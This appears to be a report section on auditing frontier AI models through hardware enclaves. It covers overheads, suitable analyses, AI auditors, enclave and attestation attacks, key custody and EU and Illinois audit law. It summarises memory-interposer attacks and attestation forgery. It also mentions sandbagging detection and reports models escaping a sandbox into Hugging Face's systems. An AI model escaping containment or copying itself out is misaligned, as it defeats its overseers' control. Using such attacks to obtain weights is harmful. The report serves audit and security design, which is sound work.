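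Most of the overhead came from running step by step. Without hooks, this produced an overhead of 33.1% (middle row of the table), and the hooks added about five percentage points.

These percentages compare each setup with the same setup outside the enclave, so they leave out the larger slowdown from running step by step. Running this way made the unnamed model about 3.6 times slower even without encryption. At the same ratios, a job that normally takes ten hours would take about 35 hours with hooks on an unprotected machine and 49 hours in the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers with hooks step by step and replaying the rest, but they leave this to future work.

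Other measurements show that the overhead depends heavily on the software and the workload. Verma and Drean, who also write for Tinfoil, found that the enclave slowed the production of each token by from about 1% with software adapted to it to over 100% with unadapted software and few simultaneous requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the overhead on an H200 is high for short inputs and small batches and falls as either grows. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput on the older H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that changes to software and settings remove most of the overhead on the newer Blackwell chips. NVIDIA also claims that the overhead on these chips is minimal.

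An auditor who probes thousands of prompts in large batches will therefore probably face a smaller slowdown than one who tries a single prompt at a time. Either slowdown is small compared with the 12,000-fold slowdown from homomorphic encryption in the Llama experiment.

### What exists and what is still a design

In the programme for a November 2026 event with Pour Demain, OpenMined describes the cost measurements as the first of their kind and concludes that the obstacle to deep audits is now "institutional design" rather than physics or economics. Alejandro Tlaie, who did the research at Pour Demain, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September 2026. The measurements support the claim about cost, but a fast enclave can still leak weights through its results.

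| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Large model in an enclave with several GPUs | Built and timed with GLM-5.1 |
| Hooks that read activations | Built and timed, with existing software |
| Access and export controls | Demonstrated by Pour Demain, with no reported attempt to defeat them |
| Standard instrument interface | Designed, but still needs implementation and testing |
| Test of internals with secrets on both sides | Not reported; the Gemini pilot used prompts and answers only |
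| European pilot with an evaluator, a governance partner and a leading developer | Proposed |

GLM-5.1 was a convenient model for the test because its weights are public. No developer had to decide whether to trust the export controls, and nobody had a reason to attack them. A stronger test would have a skilled team try to recover a secret weight matrix with the same instruments, then publish how much of the matrix the team recovered.

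Verma and Drean point out that confidential mode encrypts the links between GPUs on Blackwell chips but not on the H200's generation. A model spread over eight H200s constantly sends partial results across those links, where someone with physical access to the machine might be able to read them.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the underlying enclave technology "production-ready", which is reasonable if it means companies can run large models this way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is more cautious and says the gap between demonstrations and production systems is substantial. It adds that most work so far concerns running models rather than training them, and that there are no common standards for checking different makers' enclaves. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that the technology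 has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. A developer could sensibly use an enclave alongside contracts, monitoring and restricted logins, but shouldn't replace them with it.

### Which analyses fit

The design works best when the auditor knows what to measure and needs only a small result. It suits open-ended research much less well.

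| Analysis | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for a named property | Good | One score per prompt is enough |
| Steering with an agreed pattern | Good | The auditor needs only the model's answers |
| Comparing two versions' output scores | Good | The full lists of scores can stay inside, and only the most changed tokens leave |
| Fine-tuning with a fixed program | Fair | The auditor supplies examples, and the new weights stay inside |
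| Sparse autoencoder | Fair | Training can happen inside, but labelling the features requires many exports |
| Fine-tuning with the auditor's own code | Poor | The code could hide weights in the model's answers |
| Free exploration | Poor | The auditor can't say in advance what to measure or export |
| Tools invented during the audit | Poor | Somebody has to review each tool first |
| Reading the weights | None | The result is the secret itself |

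The enclave makes comparing output scores safer, because the auditor no longer receives the full lists of scores that could expose the model's last layer.

Fixed fine-tuning would cover the method that exposed Cedar in the sandbagging contest. The slowdown from using an enclave is manageable. Verma and Drean found that training in one reduced throughput by 18 to 32%. The reduction was larger with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, than when they trained the whole model.

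Free exploration conflicts with attestation, because a measurement identifies the software that an enclave loads at the start but can't cover commands that a person types later. *INTCC* (Bing, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tries to resolve this by dividing the enclave's software into two parts. The user types commands into a controller that contains only placeholders for the secret data. A second program, which attestation covers, holds the data, carries out the commands and releases only results that meet agreed rules.

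An auditor might type a command to average the activations at layer 40. The controller would show a placeholder for the average, which the auditor could use in further calculations. The auditor would see the actual number only if a rule allowed its release. The system produces a zero-knowledge proof that the commands obeyed the rules, so the auditor doesn't have to show the commands to the developer.

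Bing and colleagues report less than 5% overhead for fine-tuning and less than 17% for data analysis. Their examples involve private training data and datasets, not a secret model. Their system doesn't solve the problem of changing probes, because somebody still has to write release rules that a determined auditor can't combine to cause a leak.

An auditor who needs more freedom could work inside the developer's company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators access to a developer's live internal systems, and argues that this would let them assess risks that existing evaluations barely address. The auditor could then follow up an unexpected result without first submitting a request for approval. But the developer controls the building and the computers, so the auditor's methods are much harder to keep secret, and the paper describes the approach as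 underdeveloped. An embedded auditor could first find out which questions are worth asking, and the enclave could then be used to repeat the resulting tests on each new version of the model.

### Who chooses the instruments?

A developer that chooses the auditor's instruments can leave out the one that would expose a fault. For example, it might allow probes only in early layers when the signs of deception appear in later ones. The auditor's measurements would be accurate and signed, but they would miss those signs.

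One remedy is to have the auditor write the tools and both sides approve them, as Trask and colleagues arranged for the evaluation code in the Gemini pilot. The developer could still reject a tool, so the audit report should list each rejected tool and the developer's stated reason. Readers could then judge whether the developer was protecting its weights or avoiding a test.

Joint review carries a risk for the auditor, because a developer that sees a tool could train its next model to defeat it. The auditor can limit this risk by separating the code from the labelled texts used to train a linear probe. The code is standard, so the developer learns little from reading it. The texts are the valuable part because they determine what the probe detects, and the auditor can send them to the enclave encrypted. The developer would still need a guarantee, such as a limit on the number of probes,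 that the texts don't turn the probe into a tool for copying activations.

### An AI auditor inside the enclave

Another way to allow free exploration is to have a language model do it. The online post *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an openly available model that runs in an enclave and examines private data for two parties that don't trust each other. Both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the program code, the instructions to the model and the permitted output, which can be as small as a single yes or no.

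The post applies this to monitoring conversations and checking a company's practices, but a similar arrangement could be used to examine a model's internals. The AI auditor could read raw activations, follow up on an odd result and write a new probe halfway through, because none of this would leave the enclave. If it answered one yes-or-no question a week, its answers would release at most 52 bits a year.

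A one-bit answer is very safe for the developer but weak evidence for everyone else, because nobody outside can check the reasoning behind it. The AI auditor may also perform poorly, like the AuditBench agent that missed a clear clue from a sparse autoencoder. Before relying on an AI auditor, the parties could test it on models with planted faults, such as the 56 from AuditBench, and measure how many of the faults it finds.

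The developer might also deceive the AI auditor. Because the auditor is openly available, the developer can test text on its own copy until it finds some that makes the auditor report no fault, then put that text in the material under review. The post suggests choosing at random between several AI auditors, so that a trick would have to work on all of them, and letting each side add a secret filter for suspicious text. One reader objected that the data is too easy to tamper with before it reaches the box, and suggested connecting the auditor directly to the data centre. For an audit of internals, the equivalent safeguard would be to check that the weights in the enclave have the same hash as the weights in production.

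The post also proposes a procedure for false alarms. A company that the AI auditor wrongly accuses can submit further evidence or a second question, which the auditor examines inside the enclave under rules that both parties have signed. Resolving a false alarm would be harder for internals than for conversations, because a company can show that a suspicious name in a message belongs to one of its products but may have no simple explanation for an unusual pattern of activations.

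A public demonstration runs the whole process in an enclave, but it isn't secure, because anyone can sign in as both parties and read each side's data. Nobody with a real interest in breaking the protections has tried to.

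## What happens when the enclave or the authorisation server is compromised?

Researchers have repeatedly broken the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors since 2025, in two cases with parts costing less than $200. An attacker who does the same could read a decrypted model, or obtain its data key by passing off an ordinary computer as an approved enclave. Someone who takes over the authorisation server doesn't need to attack the enclave.

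### From the chip maker's key to the data key

The authorisation server cannot directly inspect the machine that asks for a data key, so it relies on a chain of signatures that starts with the chip maker. On Intel servers, Intel certifies a secret key unique to each machine. That key certifies an attestation key, which signs the attestation reports. The authorisation server checks the whole chain before it releases the data key.

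Each part of this arrangement can fail separately.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker's root key | Certify processors that don't exist | Identity checks |
| One machine's attestation key | Sign false reports on an ordinary computer | Identity checks, and any list of approved machines that omits this one |
| The measurement in a report | Pass off a modified program as the approved one | Identity checks |
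| The enclave's memory | Read the weights while the approved program runs | Nothing, once the model is loaded |
| The list of reference values | Approve a modified program | Identity checks |
| The authorisation server | Send the data key to anyone | The need for a copy of the encrypted file |
| The data key | Decrypt every copy of that file | The need for a copy of the encrypted file |

Identity checks are no obstacle if the attacker is the auditor or has stolen the auditor's credentials.

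### Attacks through the memory modules

A server's processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. However, someone with physical access to the machine can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to record or disturb the traffic. Academic teams published four such attacks between September 2025 and September 2026. They affect Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

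| Attack | Products affected | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 (older) | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 | Intel's certified machine key, and signing keys from a program on AMD |
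| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, a victim's memory and a forged measurement |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

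The attacks from 2025 exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. If an enclave writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, so an observer can see when a value recurs and may be able to work out what it is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers resisted this because they varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up that protection to expand encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The 140-gigabyte model in the earlier examples is over 270 times the size of the memory the older design could protect.

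The DDRop attack instead makes selected writes to memory disappear. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect that it is out of date. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this on TDX to replace the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original settings. Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the attacker can do the rest through software.

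Their $159 figure covers parts for one device in a batch of ten, but not labour or research. They have published the designs, so the next team can skip much of the research.

### How the makers answered

Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside what these products promise. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says it doesn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and refers to a 2021 publication that had already stated the limits of its memory encryption. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) gives the same answer for newer Xeon processors, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which describes the effect on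 AMD as more limited.

Intel offers an optional mode, on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, that checks memory integrity cryptographically, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this kind of protection would stop attackers from using DDRop to tamper with somebody else's virtual machine, but attackers could still forge the measurement of their own. A complete fix needs new hardware, because Intel has indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

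Intel and AMD say their processors don't protect against physical attacks by themselves. RAND's two highest security levels require enclaves with this protection, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The lack of it weakens the case for using enclaves against an untrusted host, which is the party most likely to have physical access.

AMD responded differently to an attack that needs no physical access. In Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, a malicious host interferes with the processor's memory protection during startup. The host can then read protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD assigned the vulnerability a CVE and listed firmware updates,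 including for two older generations. An authorisation server can refuse machines that lack the update.

That refusal depends on accurate evidence of the firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed used to derive a chip's attestation key. A chip attacked this way can appear up to date without being secure, and updating its firmware later doesn't make the stolen seed secret again.

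### Why a stolen key passes every check

In the earlier example of two key requests, the server released the key to an audit program whose measurement began with 7c1e. Suppose a thief has stolen an attestation key from another machine of the same type and has the auditor's password. The thief writes a report on an ordinary computer, copies in the approved measurement and signs it.

| Check | Approved enclave | Thief's computer |
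|---|---|---|
| Auditor's credentials | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | Fresh | Fresh |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Program measurement | 7c1e… | 7c1e…, typed in by the thief |
| GPU evidence | Genuine | Genuine, but from somebody else's GPU |
| Temporary public key | Made in the enclave | Made by the thief |
| Decision | Release the key | Release the key |

A signature shows only that someone used the right key. The nonce doesn't stop someone who has stolen that key, because the thief can sign a new nonce each time. The server then encrypts the data key in a form the thief can decrypt. If the thief also has the encrypted file, they can decrypt the model on an unprotected computer.

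The GPU row is based on a demonstration by Chuang and colleagues, who presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads outside any enclave, without needing to break the GPU. Checking the processor and the GPU therefore gives less assurance than two independent checks would, because the processor's report ties the GPU to the right machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that depends less on the processor. Only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the processor just forwards the encrypted weights to it. In the more common arrangement, the program on the processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so an attacker who breaks the processor's enclave can read the weights while they are decrypted.

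An attacker can also divert a connection to the wrong machine without forging a report. A study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined attested TLS, a protocol that combines an encrypted connection with an enclave's evidence. It tested seven ways of linking the two, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. An auditor could check the right enclave and then send secret test questions to the wrong one. The weakness affected products in use, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

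### Whoever houses the machine can attack it

Each possible host of an audit has a different reason to attack the enclave. An auditor could steal the weights, and a developer could read the auditor's secret questions, which was also a risk in the Gemini pilot.

A developer could also forge the result of an attested test like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed. If a model's true rate of toxic answers were 2.4%, a developer with a stolen attestation key could sign a report of 0.1% without running the test, and the signature would still be valid. The developer would have to be willing to commit fraud, but it wouldn't need to break into anyone else's premises.

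An independent data centre has less to gain from either secret, though its staff still have access. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention contractors, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access. The last may matter most for an advanced model, since a government that wants the weights could order the data centre to admit government technicians.

The cost of the equipment is unlikely to deter attackers. The TEE.fail equipment costs about $1,000, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. The main obstacles are skill and access to the right machine. A thief who only needs an attestation key can buy a server and attack it at home, unless the authorisation server accepts only particular machines.

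### Risks in the components and risks in the design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks of confidential inference into two groups. Systemic risks are flaws in the components that every such system relies on, including processors, accelerators and cryptographic algorithms. Introduced risks come from how a team designs, builds or configures its own system.

The processor attacks described above are all systemic. An audit team can't redesign an Intel processor, but it can install updates and follow new research. For RAND's highest security level, Pattern Labs and Anthropic add a standing team of experts to look for undiscovered flaws in the components. Introduced risks are within the audit team's control, and the paper recommends security reviews, simulated attacks and several layers of defence.

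An error in the software or setup can expose a model even if the hardware has no flaws. For example, if the authorisation server accepts an enclave in debug mode, the host can watch the program decrypt the weights. The computer that builds the audit program is another target, because malicious code inserted there becomes part of the approved measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk about enclave build tools that developers were downloading over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have replaced them.

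Developers can easily forget to remove old versions of an audit program from the approved list. Suppose version 1.3 has a flaw that lets its user run any command, and it stays on the list after the developer approves version 1.4. An attacker can start version 1.3 on genuine hardware, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

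### Attacks on the authorisation server

An attacker who takes over the authorisation server gets more than one who breaks into a single enclave, because the server may hold keys to many models. The damage also depends on whether the attacker can copy the keys or only use them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a good key management system never hands out its master keys and performs only a few fixed operations, such as decrypting a data key. An attacker could then misuse the server until someone notices, but couldn't take the master keys.

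If the master key is stolen, the thief can decrypt every file that depends on it without sending another request, including copies made before the developer changes the data keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may store encrypted models for years, hoping to obtain a key later. The developer therefore still has a reason to restrict who can download the ciphertext. Using separate keys for different models would limit the loss from any one theft.

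An attacker may not need a key, because anyone with permission to edit the key-release policy can in effect decrypt the model, even if the policy currently names only approved enclaves. In one example, someone takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights there and edits the policy to allow their own request. A dishonest administrator can do the same. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks and a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the dangers its design doesn't cover.

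The server's location affects which of these attacks are possible. A cloud provider's built-in key service is convenient, but the provider has access to the machines behind it. A server on the developer's own premises avoids that, although the developer then has to build the service securely and validate attestation reports correctly. If the developer skips one check, an attacker may be able to get a malicious enclave approved.

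The remaining option Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. They read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. This setup protects against administrators and policy changes but exposes the key to every attack on the enclave. Given TEE.fail and DDRop, it is much safer in a guarded building than on hardware an adversary can open.

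An outage can stop an audit that depends on renewed permission, though it doesn't leak anything. If permission must be renewed every 30 minutes, a ten-minute outage at a random time has a one-in-three chance of shutting down a program that tries to renew only once, at the deadline. A program that starts trying ten minutes before the deadline would survive any outage shorter than ten minutes. A host can also switch the machine off, and NVIDIA says confidential computing isn't a defence against denial of service. An audit contract could extend the audit by any time lost in these ways, so that neither the developer nor the host gains by causing delays.

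### Which defence helps against which failure

None of the available defences covers both a broken enclave and a compromised authorisation server.

| Defence | Helps against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded premises | Outsiders with interposers | Staff, government orders and hardware altered before delivery |
| List of approved machines | Keys stolen from other machines | Attacks on a listed machine |
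| Several independent attestation sources | Forgery of one source | Theft from the enclave's memory |
| Split keys | An insider or intruder at one key holder | A false report that every key holder accepts |
| Short-lived permissions | Continued use after revocation | Weights copied before the permission expires |
| Tamper-evident logs | Hidden policy changes and key releases | The theft itself |
| Purpose-built secure hardware | Physical access | Bad policies and faulty audit programs |

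Guarded premises and a list of approved machines work best together. *TEE Anchor* says machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attack better, and proposes that organisations endorse them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also proposes a way to assure users that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre. Intel says owners can show which machines they control by identifying those machines' certificates. An authorisation server with such a list would refuse the thief in the earlier example, whose key came from an unlisted machine.

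The list wouldn't stop an attacker who has physical access to a listed machine. In DDRop, the processor signs the false report, so the machine's identity is correct. Someone has to inspect the listed machines for interposers before the audit and guard them throughout it.

Using several attestation sources helps only if the authorisation server requires all of them and no single compromise lets an attacker forge them all. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of forging each of two reports, the chance of forging both is 0.01%, but the chance of forging at least one is 1.99%. A server that accepts either report is therefore less secure than one that uses a single source. The second source could be a statement from the data centre about which machine it has installed, since a stolen Intel key wouldn't let an attacker forge that.

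Splitting the data key among three parties has a similar limitation. If each party checks the same Intel report before releasing its share, an attacker with one stolen attestation key can deceive all three. The arrangement is stronger if one party also confirms the machine's location by other means, or phones the auditor to check that the request is real.

Short-lived permissions expire too slowly to prevent an attacker from copying the model. At one gigabit per second, an attacker who can read the enclave's memory could send out the 140-gigabyte model within a 30-minute renewal interval. Limiting the machine's outgoing bandwidth would help more. At ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take about 31 hours, and an operator who monitors the traffic might notice it. A bandwidth limit would not stop an attacker from sending out a stolen data key, which is only 32 bytes.

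In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The auditor or another outside party should keep a copy of the latest hash. Otherwise, an administrator could rewrite the whole log and recompute the hashes without being detected. A forged request would look normal in the log, but investigators might notice that a key was released when the auditor wasn't working.

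Purpose-built hardware could address the physical weakness. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a proposal to put AI chips in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a separate processor that checks how they are used. If the enclosure also contained the memory modules, an attacker would have to break it open before fitting an interposer. Such hardware can erase its keys when it detects an intrusion. The proposal calls for an open design, so the auditor's experts could examine it instead of trusting the maker. The hardware would not correct a bad release policy, and an audit today has to use the processors that data centres already have.

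## Who should control the keys, and what access does the law give auditors?

Whoever runs the authorisation server can allow or refuse an audit. The developer could run it, or leave it to the auditor, a regulator or an independent custodian. Each release could also require approval from several parties. The EU's rules for evaluating AI models and Illinois's new audit requirement cover only the access that a developer owes an auditor, not who should hold the keys.

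### Four arrangements

In *CCC response to UK Gov Secure AI infrastructure CFI*, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, lists key-release controls among the current protections against weight theft but warns that privileged access to infrastructure remains a structural risk. The administrators of an authorisation server have such access, so each organisation that can release the key on its own is another place from which the model can leak.

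The developer can leak the model under any arrangement because it has the plaintext from training. An auditor who receives a decrypted copy can also leak it. The table excludes this second risk and compares what control of the key adds.

| Who controls the key | Who can block an audit | Who can leak the model | Who can be held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for refusals and for leaks |
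| Auditor or regulator | Developer, by withholding the encrypted file | Developer, and the auditor or regulator | Unclear after a leak, since each can blame the other |
| Independent custodian | Custodian, or the developer by withholding the file | Developer and custodian | Custodian, as far as it can pay |
| Several parties jointly | Any party whose approval is essential, or the developer by withholding the file | Developer, and any group that can approve a release | Each party, for its own recorded decision |

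An auditor who has the key also needs the correct encrypted file. A developer that wants to avoid an audit could refuse to send the file, or encrypt a safer version of the model and send that instead. To rule this out, the developer would have to deposit the encrypted model and a signed hash of the plaintext weights with a third party when it releases the model to the public, and do the same for every later version.

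Under the second arrangement, it is hard to assign blame for a leak because everyone who decrypts the same ciphertext gets identical weights. A regulator that holds five developers' keys is also a more attractive target than any one of them, since a single break-in could unlock all five models.

A custodian's main advantage is that it has no stake in what the auditor finds. But if its contract penalises leaks and not unjustified refusals, it will tend to refuse whenever it is unsure, so the contract has to require it to release the key when certain conditions hold. A custodian also may not be able to pay for a mistake. One with $10 million in assets and insurance couldn't fully compensate a developer for a leaked model that cost several times as much to train.

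Joint approval makes a leak through the key holders less likely, because an intruder has to deceive more than one of them. It can also make audits easier to block. If the developer and a custodian must both agree, and each independently refuses or fails to answer 10% of legitimate requests, about 19% of requests would fail, compared with 10% if either decided alone. Requiring approval from any two of three key holders would lower the failure rate, but the developer would lose its veto.

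### Should the developer keep control?

The best argument for letting the developer control the keys is that it already has the weights, so giving a second organisation the power to decrypt them adds a risk without removing one. The developer also loses the most from a theft, so it has the most reason to pay for good security. Developer control also makes it clear whom to sue if something goes wrong.

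A developer can hold the key without having the final say over access. A law can order the developer to decrypt its model and punish it for refusing, just as a court can order someone to open a safe without keeping a copy of the key. The public authority then never has to guard the key itself.

The argument for independent control of the keys is that a developer has the strongest motive to refuse an audit when it expects a bad result. Without refusing outright, it can reject the one tool the audit needs. It can also take two weeks to review the auditor's software and release the model in the meantime, and a fine months later doesn't recover the lost time.

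Investigators can depend heavily on the company they are investigating. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The paper describes this as a limit on access and capacity and doesn't accuse OpenAI of hiding anything, but the investigators had no other way to reach the model.

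For routine audits, the developer has the stronger case for controlling the keys, provided that an outsider keeps the record of requests and refusals. The developer would run the authorisation server, which would send each request and refusal to an outside log as it happened. A regulator could then see, for example, that a developer had refused four requests in a month, and demand the reasons.

After a serious incident, the developer might delete or retrain the model version that caused it. Depositing an encrypted copy would preserve the evidence. In this case, it makes sense to split the key between the developer and a custodian, and to let a court order the developer to provide its part.

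Both proposals depend on a public authority with the power to demand access, and the European Commission now has that power.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, as amended to July 2026, the office can do this either to check whether a developer complies with the Act, when the documents the office has received aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. Systemic risks are risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The office must consult the European AI Board before it evaluates a model. Article 92 doesn't require regular audits of every model.

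Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through an API (an interface that lets other programs query the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it doesn't mention weights. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines for failing to provide access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, fills that gap. It lists the kinds of access that the Commission may request:

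- an API, or internal access
- source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction

The access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can use. The last item on the list appears to cover steering the model and reading its activations, since both involve its state while it runs. The Commission can therefore demand white-box access but doesn't have to, and its request must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

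The regulation says nothing about encryption keys. Three of its provisions nevertheless matter for an encrypted model.

The first rule forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A developer that supplied the ciphertext but withheld the key would plainly break it. A separate provision treats unusable digital information as not received, so an encrypted file without a key would probably count as no answer.

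An enclave is a harder case. The sample audit policy described earlier allowed only charts and statistics to leave, up to 50 megabytes a day. That limit wouldn't hinder the Commission in probing for knowledge of one class of pathogens, but it might well materially impede its experts if they wanted to explore the activations freely. The developer would say that the evaluation remains appropriate without free exploration, and the regulation doesn't settle which side is right.

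The Commission can also set minimum speed requirements. An enclave that slows the model by a third might meet them, but homomorphic encryption would be far too slow.

The last of the three is about logs. The Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This protects the test questions, but an authorisation server's log is also the main evidence of who obtained a key. If the developer has to switch it off and a copy of the model later appears online, investigators will lack that evidence. The sealed log suggested earlier, which the parties open only in a dispute, would protect the questions and preserve the evidence. The regulation doesn't mention this option, but its wording could allow it.

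### Who guards the weights during an EU evaluation?

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It chooses them from a standing list or the Act's scientific panel, or through an open call or ordinary procurement. The developer may object that an expert isn't independent or lacks the required qualifications, but it can't veto the appointment.

Experts must keep what they see confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* sets out the aim that everyone who applies the Act should protect intellectual property, trade secrets and confidential business information. A recital only helps to interpret the law, but the Commission's implementing regulation requires experts to commit to confidentiality under Article 78 of the Act and obey the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that expert has security protocols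 or access to somebody else's.

The regulation names no security standard for those protocols, though RAND's security levels would have been an obvious reference point. An expert at a university and one at a national cybersecurity agency must meet the same written requirements, and the Commission decides how strictly to apply them. If an expert fails to maintain adequate measures, the Commission may end the appointment, but that can't undo a leak of the weights that has already happened.

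The Commission can avoid most of this danger by requesting internal access on the developer's machines, which creates no new copy of the model. If it requests the weights themselves, it takes on the same risks as any other auditor with a decrypted copy.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission may never evaluate a given model, but the Code of Practice covers the developer's own assessments. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba don't appear on the Commission's list. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other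 way that it does.

Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess their most capable models. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarises the "adequate access" those evaluators should receive. This access can include activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. That covers nearly everything an auditor needs for the analyses described earlier, except the weights. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

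Two exemptions weaken the requirement for outside evaluation. A developer can skip it if somebody has already shown a comparable model to be safe, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Stricter security conditions for handling a model's internals make the second exemption easier to use, because fewer evaluators can meet them and the developer can more easily report that none were available.

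The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also defines the attackers a developer should consider. One is a non-state group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months to work, up to €1 million to spend and no existing access to the target. Such a group could easily afford the equipment for a TEE.fail attack, but it would first have to get physical access to the machine. The code's definition of insider threats covers hostile staff, AI models that copy themselves to outside systems and accidental leaks.

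A signatory to the Code must report the theft of weights within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Code treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has used the stolen copy. It also requires signatories to keep a detailed description of each model's architecture for the AI Office. The office can therefore learn a model's design without decrypting its weights, even if the developer considers that design a trade secret.

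### Illinois requires an audit every year

Illinois's law, SB 315, has a narrower purpose but applies on a fixed schedule. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois followed California and New York in regulating large AI developers and went further by requiring an independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, developers of such models with annual revenues above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the audit's result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.

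The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is a published document in which the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the developer must follow it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident of certain kinds, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage.

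The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The section on audits doesn't mention keys or access to weights or internals. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to fine-tune each new model on biology questions to see whether hidden knowledge appears. An auditor could read the test report and logs, or ask to repeat the test on the model. The Act doesn't specify whether a model counts as a material, and a developer could reasonably argue that the report is enough.

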